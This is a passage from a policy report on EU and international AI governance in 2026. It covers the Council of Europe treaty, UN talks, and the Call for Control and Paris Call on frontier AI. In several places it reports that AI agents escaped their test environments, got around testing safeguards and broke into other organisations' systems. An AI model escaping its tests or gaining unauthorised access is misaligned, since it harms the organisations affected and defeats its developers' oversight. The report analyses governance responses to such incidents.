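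The EU can consistently want more companies to use AI and require the developers of the most capable models to control their risks. Von der Leyen's claim that safety helps business is also plausible, since a hospital is more likely to buy a model it can trust. But combining these aims left the EU enforcing rules on frontier models with little support from the summits, while the US was openly hostile to European regulation.

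The investment plan could also change the EU's interests. Foreign firms now bear most of the costs of the AI Act's strictest rules. If the gigafactories and the Grand Challenge succeed, European developers will bear more of them, and the AI Office will have to supervise models that the Commission helped fund.

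## The Council of Europe treaty and the United Nations talks

At the AI summits, the EU signs texts alongside some or all of its member states. Its legal position differs in two other forums. In the Council of Europe, whose 46 member states include all 27 EU countries, the EU has joined a binding treaty on AI in place of those 27. At the United Nations (UN), the EU has no vote, and its member states vote individually.

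### What the treaty requires

The treaty, known for short as the Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can join too.

Governments that ratify the treaty must ensure that the AI activities it covers respect seven principles, including equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. If an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, that person must be able to get information about it, challenge its decisions and complain to an authority. People must also know when they are dealing with an AI system. Governments must repeatedly assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, act to reduce them, and be able to ban or suspend particular uses.

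The treaty has little to do with the dangers that the Bletchley signatories emphasised. It is technology-neutral, so it has no separate category for frontier AI and no threshold for dangerous capabilities. It also applies existing rights to AI rather than creating new ones, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with negotiators.

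### Why the Commission negotiated

The Council of Europe's governments decided in June 2022 to negotiate a treaty, while the AI Act was still a draft. The two texts were likely to overlap, and EU law prevents member states from making their own agreements that may affect common EU rules. In November 2022 the Council of the EU therefore authorised the Commission to negotiate for all 27 member states.

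Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks until they received that mandate, according to Hoxtell, and serious negotiations began only in spring 2023. The delay irritated other delegations but made sense for the EU, because a treaty finished first could have conflicted with the law EU legislators were still writing.

The Commission and the US then dominated the negotiations. The Commission and many member states preferred a flexible treaty with many parties to a strict one with few. The EU gave up little by accepting a loose text, since the AI Act would bind companies and authorities in Europe anyway.

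### The dispute over private companies

The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them by default and to let governments exempt them. The US wanted it to cover only public authorities by default, with governments free to add companies. American negotiators said they could sign only on those terms, because the Biden administration had little legal authority to regulate private AI. Canada, Japan and the UK supported the US position.

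The result was closer to the American position. The treaty automatically covers public authorities and companies that act for them, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For other companies, each government must address the risks but can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations or take other measures. The Commission secured a rule requiring each government to declare its choice.

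That rule makes weak choices visible but does not prevent them. Campaign groups had argued that most risks to human rights come from the private sector, yet a government can join the treaty while asking little of its companies. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three declarations. The EU and Norway chose to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, and Ukraine chose other measures.

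### National security and research

The US wanted the treaty to cover more national security uses of AI than the EU did. American officials argued that governments that respect human rights should not exempt their security services. They also thought that covering security uses would keep countries such as China from joining unless they accepted the limits.

The Commission had no mandate to agree to this. Member states had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and wanted the same exclusion in the treaty. The US eventually gave way. Governments do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

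The exemption kept the treaty consistent with EU law, but Hoxtell concludes that it excluded some of the AI uses that most affect people's rights. The EU's complaint that leaving out companies would weaken the treaty applies equally to leaving out intelligence agencies.

The treaty also exempts research and development, except where testing an AI system may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception could affect the argument over models that escape during testing, because an agent that breaks out of a test and copies people's private messages arguably interferes with their right to privacy. But the treaty binds governments, and it gives the AI Office no new powers over OpenAI or Anthropic. Once it is in force, the Commission could at most cite it to support a broad reading of the AI Act.

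### Carrying out the treaty through the AI Act

The Council of the European Union decided that the EU would carry out the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU laws. The Act's bans match the treaty's provision for prohibiting certain uses, and its rules for chatbots match the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Its rules for high-risk systems should implement much of the rest of the treaty, alongside EU laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety.

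In July 2026, two months after ratifying the treaty, the EU postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. If the treaty takes effect before then, part of the law meant to implement it will not yet apply. The EU would have to rely more on older privacy and anti-discrimination laws, which were not written with AI in mind.

### One ratification out of five

The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that members consented to the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In late October 2026, the Dutch database listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories, but only the EU had ratified it.

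| | Signed | Ratified | Declared choice on private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Apply the treaty's obligations through the AI Act |
| **UK** | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
| **US** | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
| **China** | No | No | None |

The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, and at least three of the five must be Council of Europe member states, the Law Gazette reported. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The EU joined in place of its own member states, so the three must come from the Council's other 19 members, such as Norway, Switzerland and the UK. Fifteen of those 19 have signed, but none had ratified by late October, so the treaty cannot take effect before early 2027.

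The EU's decision to join alone may have slowed the treaty, because three member states could have met the requirement if they had been able to ratify individually.

Joining alone could also leave the EU with only one vote, the same as Andorra, in the Conference of the Parties. The conference will oversee the treaty once it is in force and can consider amendments. The Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27 votes, one for each member state. But the parties have to agree on their rules by consensus, so any one of them could block this. If that happens, the Council wants the Commission to propose that member states join the treaty alongside the EU.

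The UK has set no date for ratifying the treaty. Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked the government for one in February. The question came up again on 23 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A minister replied that the treaty was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and allowed regulation by sector. If that is right, Britain could probably ratify easily, but the minister gave no date.

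The US is even less likely to ratify soon, and Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely under President Trump. The Commission made concessions on private companies largely so that the US could join, and it may end up with the weaker text and no US ratification.

### An observer at the United Nations

Only states can be members of the UN, and each of the 193 members has a vote in the General Assembly. The EU has been an observer there since 1974. A 2011 resolution lets the EU's representatives speak in debates and present proposals that EU member states have agreed on, but they cannot vote or put forward candidates. The 27 national delegations try to agree on a common position, but UN rules do not require them to vote the same way.

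France has a permanent seat and a veto in the 15-member Security Council, which deals with international peace and security. Denmark, Greece and Latvia also have seats in 2026. Article 34 of the Treaty on European Union requires member states on the Council to defend the EU's positions, but without prejudice to their responsibilities under the UN Charter. When the Council discusses AI and security, the EU therefore depends on governments it cannot instruct.

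The EU still has reasons to support the UN. Most countries have never belonged to the G7 or the network of AI safety institutes, and rules they help write are more likely to spread. The European Council's *UN General Assembly, New York* (2026) reports that its president, António Costa, stressed the EU's commitment to multilateralism and international law throughout the assembly's session that September.

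### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly set up two bodies on AI, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives all governments the same evidence to work from. According to UN India, the panel has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, and Yoshua Bengio is a co-chair. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every UN member.

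The UN panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", whether or not people misuse it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Bletchley Declaration used similar language, which the Paris and New Delhi texts dropped. The UN panel can only inform governments, whereas the EU's own Scientific Panel can send the AI Office an alert that may lead to legal action against a company.

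The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by saying that "an experiment is being run on our own societies", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He called for globally harmonised rules, but the organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported.

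The dialogue's clearest result was wider participation. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That number is hard to take literally, because at least 86 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier, which leaves at most 107 of the UN's 193 members. He may have meant only discussions about governance. Even so, Geneva was probably the first real chance for many governments to comment on rules for AI.

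### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France chaired the Security Council in September 2026 and called a high-level meeting on AI for the 23rd. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said AI must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged governments to write rules together within the UN, according to a report for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

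The other permanent members wanted different things. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for governments to ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent. Michael Kratsios, for the US, said rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. Russia's representative agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said each state should decide how.

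Researchers and company heads made more detailed proposals. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with systems for verifying what frontier models can do and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

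These proposals resemble the incident reporting and testing standards that Ursula von der Leyen had asked for at Bletchley. A shared definition would also help within the EU, where companies and lawyers disagree about which of the 2026 break-ins the AI Act required companies to report. Less than three weeks after Altman and Amodei asked for international incident reporting and testing, the Commission announced that it had demanded information about such break-ins from their companies. Neither Xinhua report mentions a resolution, and any resolution with legal force would have needed American, Chinese and Russian consent.

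### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these measures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop the framework within a year.

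Most of this list fits EU law, but parts of it go further. Guterres wanted more openness about near misses, which the AI Act does not require companies to report. He also called for independent evaluation, while the Act lets companies test their own models.

A year is very little time to agree on a framework. The Council of Europe's governments took more than two years to go from a negotiating mandate to a treaty open for signature, even though most of them already agreed on the basic principles. A framework without legal force could take less time. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to persuade governments to keep to the deadline.

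The demand for a framework came partly from countries with little power over AI companies. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said her government should buy a model only if it gets a "kill switch" to cut off access in an emergency. The EU already has a version of this power, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market in all 27 member states. A company that received the same order from Barbados would lose far less by leaving that market than by leaving the EU's.

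Guterres repeated his call at the Security Council the next day, with more emphasis on weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for negotiations on a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons and said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. The AI Act does not cover military AI, so the EU can contribute little on either subject through its own law, and these negotiations are mainly a matter for the member states.

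### China's plan and its proposed organisation

China prefers the UN to smaller groups of countries. It has a veto in the Security Council and many partners among developing countries in the General Assembly, but it does not belong to the G7 or the network of AI safety institutes. In July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at its annual AI conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points cover subjects such as infrastructure, data, technical standards, energy use and safety. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI and supports the scientific panel and the dialogue.

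At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Guterres similarly said in Shanghai a year later that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). That remark does not endorse the proposed organisation, and one of the main questions about the organisation is how it would relate to the UN's own bodies.

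The EU agrees with China that the UN should have a role, that all governments should have access to the same scientific evidence, and that developing countries need help with AI. Both signed the Paris statement, whose signatories promised to start the UN dialogue and the panel.

The EU and China disagree about what international rules should protect. The EU chose a treaty based on human rights and democracy, while China's rules require chatbots to pass tests on political content. China also puts more weight on each state's right to govern AI in its own way. The EU accepts that principle for national security, but not as a general reason to avoid outside scrutiny.

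The EU has backed the UN bodies, but there is no known EU commitment to join the proposed organisation. The EU would have reason to be cautious, because an organisation based in Shanghai could give China considerable influence over technical standards, which might then conflict with the AI Act. If only states could join, the EU would also be no better off than at the UN. But staying out would give it less say over rules that many developing countries might adopt.

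### American objections

The US opposes any UN governance of AI. In February 2026, it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the scientific panel's members, and Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi that month. In September, Guterres warned about AI risk after Trump had played it down, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that Trump brought together technology executives that month who signed an agreement relying mainly on self-regulation.

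There is a serious case for doubting the UN, which works slowly and includes governments that would like to use AI rules to control speech. Hoxtell, who supports international regulation, also thinks UN efforts are unlikely to produce meaningful rules soon, because the political systems involved differ so much. The US has a further reason to object, since most companies that would have to follow such rules are American.

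But these are arguments against giving the UN control over AI, and Guterres was asking for less. Common tests and incident reports would not let other governments run American companies. Unlike national rules alone, they would help countries that have no say over how a developer tests its model but could be harmed if it escaped.

Like the US, the EU wants to keep control of its own binding rules, which makes their positions closer than EU speeches suggest. This is why the EU insisted on carrying out the Council of Europe treaty only through EU law. The two also work together on testing methods in the network of AI safety institutes. They disagree about whether governments should negotiate common safety rules at all. The EU wants an international agreement, but at the UN it has to rely on its member states to vote for one.

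## The Call for Control and the Paris Call, autumn 2026

At the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, Ursula von der Leyen appealed for the US and the EU to cooperate on AI. The EU had a practical reason to want this, because the US was deciding without Europe which American models Europeans could use. The same month, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them.

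Two groups of governments issued declarations on frontier AI in autumn 2026, and the US joined neither. Von der Leyen signed the first, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, in September. The published lists of signatories to the second, November's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, do not include the EU.

### Von der Leyen adopts the industry's phrase

In her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen backed efforts to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and cited the AI agents that had recently escaped their test environments. She singled out "self-recursive" models, which help build better versions of themselves. She said the heads of the leading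 companies wanted to slow down on these, and "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too".

The phrase came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In an essay on 12 September, he urged competing laboratories to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also wanted them to seek an exemption from US antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

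Von der Leyen announced talks with the main laboratories but gave no date and named no companies. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) describes the talks as a discussion of how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts". Under this plan, the companies would lead and public authorities would help them.

The Commission could use competition law to help companies agree on a slowdown. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking that law, which is why Amodei wanted an exemption from Washington. But the Commission enforces the EU's own competition rules, so companies that sell in Europe might need its approval as well. The Commission has less power to impose a slowdown itself. Under the AI Act it can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but an American company could still train the next one in the US.

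Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, a campaign group, told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Her complaint has some force, because a regulator that takes its view of the danger from the companies it supervises may find it harder to question the remedies they propose. Within four weeks of the speech, the Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about their security incidents. But the warning could still be right, and the incidents gave the Commission independent grounds for concern.

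Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the EU still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a credible plan for a model that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses the second gap by requiring outside evaluators in most cases. The third is more serious because the Commission can recall a model but has not said how much doubt about human control would lead it to do so.

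Von der Leyen also said that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. In 2025 she had presented European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Nicole Lemke of interface, a European think tank, replied that Europe still needs enough technical depth in models and hardware, because expertise at the frontier also improves the ability to evaluate AI systems. Her point applies directly to the AI Office's safety unit, which is small.

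Von der Leyen wanted to work with "Canada, the United Kingdom and others" on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security. Three months after her appeal in Evian, she did not name the US as a partner.

### The three demands of the Call for Control

Five days after the speech, leaders published the Call for Control during the UN General Assembly in New York. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They had three demands:

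- **For companies:** transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- **For governments and regional organisations:** common standards, more transparency, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region.
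- **For UN member states:** to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds".

The word "mandatory" in the first demand is ambiguous. The signatories want companies to include mandatory testing in their own protocols, but do not ask governments to require it by law. Without such a law, a company could later drop the tests it had made compulsory for its engineers. Most of the signatories probably had legal duties in mind, since several are already subject to the AI Act, but a government could endorse the demand without planning any legislation.

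The third demand depends on an agreed threshold, because an institution cannot call a meeting when a model crosses a threshold its members have not set. Ministers took up the idea in Seoul in 2024, but governments have still not agreed on one. The Call also asks governments only to "explore" the institution, so its signatories made no commitment to fund it or accept its standards.

Even so, the Call for Control went further than the declaration governments had made in New Delhi seven months earlier. It mentions risk and safety, which the New Delhi declaration did not, and proposes a way to check compliance.

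### Twenty countries or twenty-one

The Finnish president's page, dated 21 September, lists von der Leyen and the leaders and ministers of 20 countries. Eight of the countries are EU member states: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 12 are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

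A day later, when the Dutch government published the text, Stanciuc counted 21 countries. The Finnish page lists 21 national signatures because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the higher figure may include Finland twice. Or another country may have joined late, since the Call remained open for other leaders to endorse.

The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call for Control. France's absence stood out because several of its EU partners had signed and it was about to chair a UN Security Council meeting on the same subject. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that not signing is different from opposing the principle, and noted that the French minister for AI had not commented. Seven weeks later, France hosted its own declaration, which cited the Call approvingly.

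Von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission, and no Council mandate for her signature is on record. It is therefore unclear whether her signature reflects EU policy or only the Commission's, and the 19 member states that did not sign may not agree with it.

### What developers promised in Paris

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the second meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, with about 50 participants in Paris and by video. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Altman, Amodei and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among them. Unlike the Call for Control, the resulting declaration was signed by both companies and governments.

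The Government of the Netherlands has published the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its firmest promises come from the developers of frontier models, who commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Covering these stages matters because the agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 came from companies' internal tests, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models at that stage. The shutdown promise is not legally binding, but it has no exemption for research.

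The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already works with outside evaluators could keep this promise without changing anything, and one that does not could argue that outside evaluation was inappropriate for its model.

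The developers used softer verbs for other subjects. They "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including through abliteration, which edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They "recognize the importance" of monitoring models for new abilities in real time and of protecting internal researchers who report problems. They committed to work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight, but set no date for having one.

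The words "within their control" also limit the shutdown promise. Four of the companies that signed, Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Hugging Face, publish or distribute models that anyone can download, and they cannot switch off other people's copies.

### What governments promised

Governments made one clear promise of their own, to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. Employees and others should be able to raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds without fear of retaliation. On liability, governments only "recognize the need" for laws to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border harm.

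The governments, researchers and developers also jointly committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare models much more easily. But the participants did not say who decides which findings are sensitive.

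They expect the international network of AI safety institutes to help make results comparable. The EU's AI Office and the American institute could shape the common framework through that network, even though neither the EU nor the US is a signatory.

In a commitment that sounds almost like regulation, the signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. How much this requires depends on where a company is. Britain has no authority that sets standards for frontier models, so the promise adds little there. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It is not a national authority, although a sensible reading of the commitment would include it.

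The third group of commitments concerns warnings. The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" and saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones. They included "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover at least some near misses. They also saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but did not commit to creating one.

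The Paris Call therefore takes up, in a voluntary form, the incident reporting and alerts that von der Leyen had proposed at Bletchley.

### From six countries to nine

Early reports named six countries. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and states that the list was still being updated. The Dutch government's list, published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Of these nine countries, Finland, France and the Netherlands are EU member states.

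The company lists differ too. The Canadian list has ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI and Domyn. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, without explanation. Canada also lists four research and campaign groups, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded.

The versions also differ slightly in wording. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants agreed that results were urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Dutch version has the same list, but the Canadian version leaves out verification. The difference has little practical effect because none of the three groups of commitments creates a verification body.

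Only five countries signed both calls: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris Call, while Germany, Spain and von der Leyen signed only the Call for Control.

The EU is on neither published list for the Paris Call, and no public explanation for its absence is known. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

### Does the Paris Call lack force?

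The French AI safety group CeSIA said that it did, Stanciuc reported. The text supports the criticism, since it sets no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk, and no date for the signatories to report on their progress. Macron wrote on X that everyone had made commitments on independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, but the text lets developers decide when outside evaluation is appropriate.

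The Paris list is also narrower in important ways than the list of supporters of a similar text from three years earlier, the Bletchley statement on safety testing. The US, the EU and Google DeepMind supported the Bletchley statement but are not on the Paris list. Meta and China are not on it either.

Google's absence matters less to the EU than to most other governments, because Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice and must follow the AI Act when it offers its models in Europe. Meta has signed neither the Code nor the Paris Call, but the Act covers it too. A government without such a law, like Sierra Leone's, has to rely on whatever these companies choose to tell it.

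Supporters can point out that the Paris Call contains promises that earlier texts lacked. The companies at Bletchley did not promise to build shutdown mechanisms for models in training, and the Seoul commitments had nothing on reporting incidents to public authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026, have publicly accepted that they should be able to stop a model before its release. If another agent escapes and its developer cannot shut it down, governments will be able to cite a specific promise by the company, though those outside the EU would mostly have to rely on embarrassing the company to enforce it.

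### The two calls beside EU law

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing before release** | "Mandatory", as part of companies' own protocols | A common framework for evaluation, still to be written | The AI Act requires evaluation of models with systemic risk; the Code calls for a full assessment before release |
| **Outside evaluators** | Yes, with sufficient access | "Where appropriate" | Not required by the Act; required by the Code, with two exceptions |
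| **Incidents** | Governments share reports of serious ones | Support for sharing information on serious incidents and early signs of harm | Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office; near misses need no separate report |
| **Shutdown** | Human control as a general principle | Developers build shutdown mechanisms, including for training | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market |
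| **Whistleblowers** | Nothing specific | Secure channels for concerns about systemic risks | A confidential channel for reporting suspected violations |
| **International body** | UN members explore creating one | Participants explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | None; the AI Office's powers stop at the EU market |

EU law already covers most of the Call for Control's first demand, at least for companies that follow the Code. But if von der Leyen wants independent evaluation to be mandatory everywhere, the Act itself does not meet her demand.

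The Commission may be planning to go further. On 4 September, Axios (2026) reported Virkkunen as saying that the EU was working on a framework for testing before deployment and for "trusted partner access", both of which the Trump administration's voluntary procedure already covers. Virkkunen also said the EU was discussing the subject with its G7 partners. A shared procedure could spare companies from repeating similar tests for each government, if the US allowed its companies to share unreleased models abroad.

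Both calls go further than EU law on incidents. Under the AI Act, reports go to the AI Office, but the office does not have to pass them on to governments outside the EU. Suppose an agent running on servers in Canada attacks companies in Spain and Kenya. Its developer might have to report to the AI Office because of the harm in Spain, while Kenya would learn of the attack only from its own victims. The governments would share that report under the Call for Control, and would at least try to classify the incident the same way under the Paris Call.

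The Paris Call also fills a gap for whistleblowers. The EU's channel is for suspected violations of the AI Act, but a dangerous experiment may be legal because the Act exempts research. The Paris wording would more easily cover an engineer who sees such an experiment.

In every other respect, EU law is much stronger, because neither call gives any government a new power over a company.

### American resistance and the midterms

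Bessent joined the Paris meeting for the Trump administration, but the US did not sign. At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios had rejected the idea of a pause. Soares and Jahangir reported that some American officials and executives argued that slowing down could give China an advantage.

That argument is a serious objection to pacing, because China signed neither call and its developers would be free to catch up. It is weaker against incident reporting or evaluation before release, which need not delay a model much. American companies that follow the EU's Code already do both. The Paris Call contains no request to slow down, so the fear of losing to China cannot fully explain why the US stayed out.

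In October, Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. The EU hoped that a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would make a global pact easier to reach. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and would probably happen again.

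Von der Leyen was more cautious, saying that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI governance but would take time. Her caution is justified, because the president, not Congress, conducts American foreign policy. Congress cannot sign a declaration for the US, and a treaty needs both the president's support and two thirds of the Senate. The US is also due to chair the G7 in 2027, which gives Trump considerable influence over the group's agenda.

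Congress could help the EU more by passing a federal law on incident reporting and outside audits, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act propose. American developers would then face similar duties at home and in Europe, and the US and the EU could compare reports without first agreeing on a pact. But Trump could veto such a law, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### The leaders' discussion in Dublin

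EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, four days after the Paris Call, for their first in-depth discussion of AI. They debated how to build a European AI industry while developing the technology responsibly. The Euronews article *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) reported that the guests included Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned that AI could escape human control.

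The figures von der Leyen announced were all about industry. According to Xinhua, she said Europe planned seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion and needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. In Paris in February 2025, the plan had been four gigafactories and a €20 billion fund.

This fits awkwardly with her September speech. Gigafactories are for training very large models, which the speech suggested Europe does not need to lead in building. They can also serve hospitals, manufacturers and researchers who adapt existing models, so the two positions are compatible if most of the computing power goes to such uses. But if European companies use it to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, American officials would be quick to point out that the EU is asking American companies to slow down while paying for their competitors to speed up.

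### Proposals from Canada and Britain

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reported that the campaign groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked the EU to support it. The name closely resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, once led. That board brings national regulators together to watch for shared risks and agree on standards, but it cannot force a country to adopt them.

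An AI board on the same model would suit the EU fairly well. The AI Office could contribute its incident reports and evaluation experience, and the EU would keep control of its own law. Governments that reject an international regulator might still join a board that only coordinates and warns. But most countries have no AI regulator to send. The financial board could rely on central banks and supervisors with long experience and legal powers over banks. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most capable bodies of its kind, yet it cannot compel a company to do anything.

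Virkkunen said in October that the EU was backing a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. She may have meant Canada's board or the institution in the Call for Control. The latter would be harder to create because it would go through the UN and would also set standards and enable verification.

The British proposal is a set of principles rather than an institution. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, he named it the Manchester Compact and said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

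The EU already requires much of this from companies in Europe, so it could support the compact without changing its law. Britain, which has no law on frontier models, would have more to do.

The G20 has one clear advantage for the EU over the UN, because the EU is a full member of the G20 but has no vote at the UN. The US, China and India are also members, and none of them signed either of the autumn calls, so a G20 agreement would cover the main AI powers missing from both. But the G20 works by consensus, so Burnham would need Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to accept the same text, and either could insist on removing the independent checks.

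## How EU law and international declarations affect each other

The EU could support Britain's Manchester Compact without changing the AI Act, but the Act and international declarations can still affect each other indirectly. Foreign companies and governments may adopt EU rules, and the Act may strengthen the EU in negotiations or leave it less room to compromise. Declarations may help governments prepare legislation or give them a reason to delay it. Pressure from abroad may also weaken the Act.

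### Companies that apply EU rules everywhere

In 2019, Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, called for an AI version of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) explain that the GDPR was the model because it led companies to change products in several countries outside the EU (a *de facto* Brussels effect) and influenced other governments' laws (a *de jure* Brussels effect). According to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, EU lawmakers cited the hope of a similar effect as a reason to pass the AI Act quickly.

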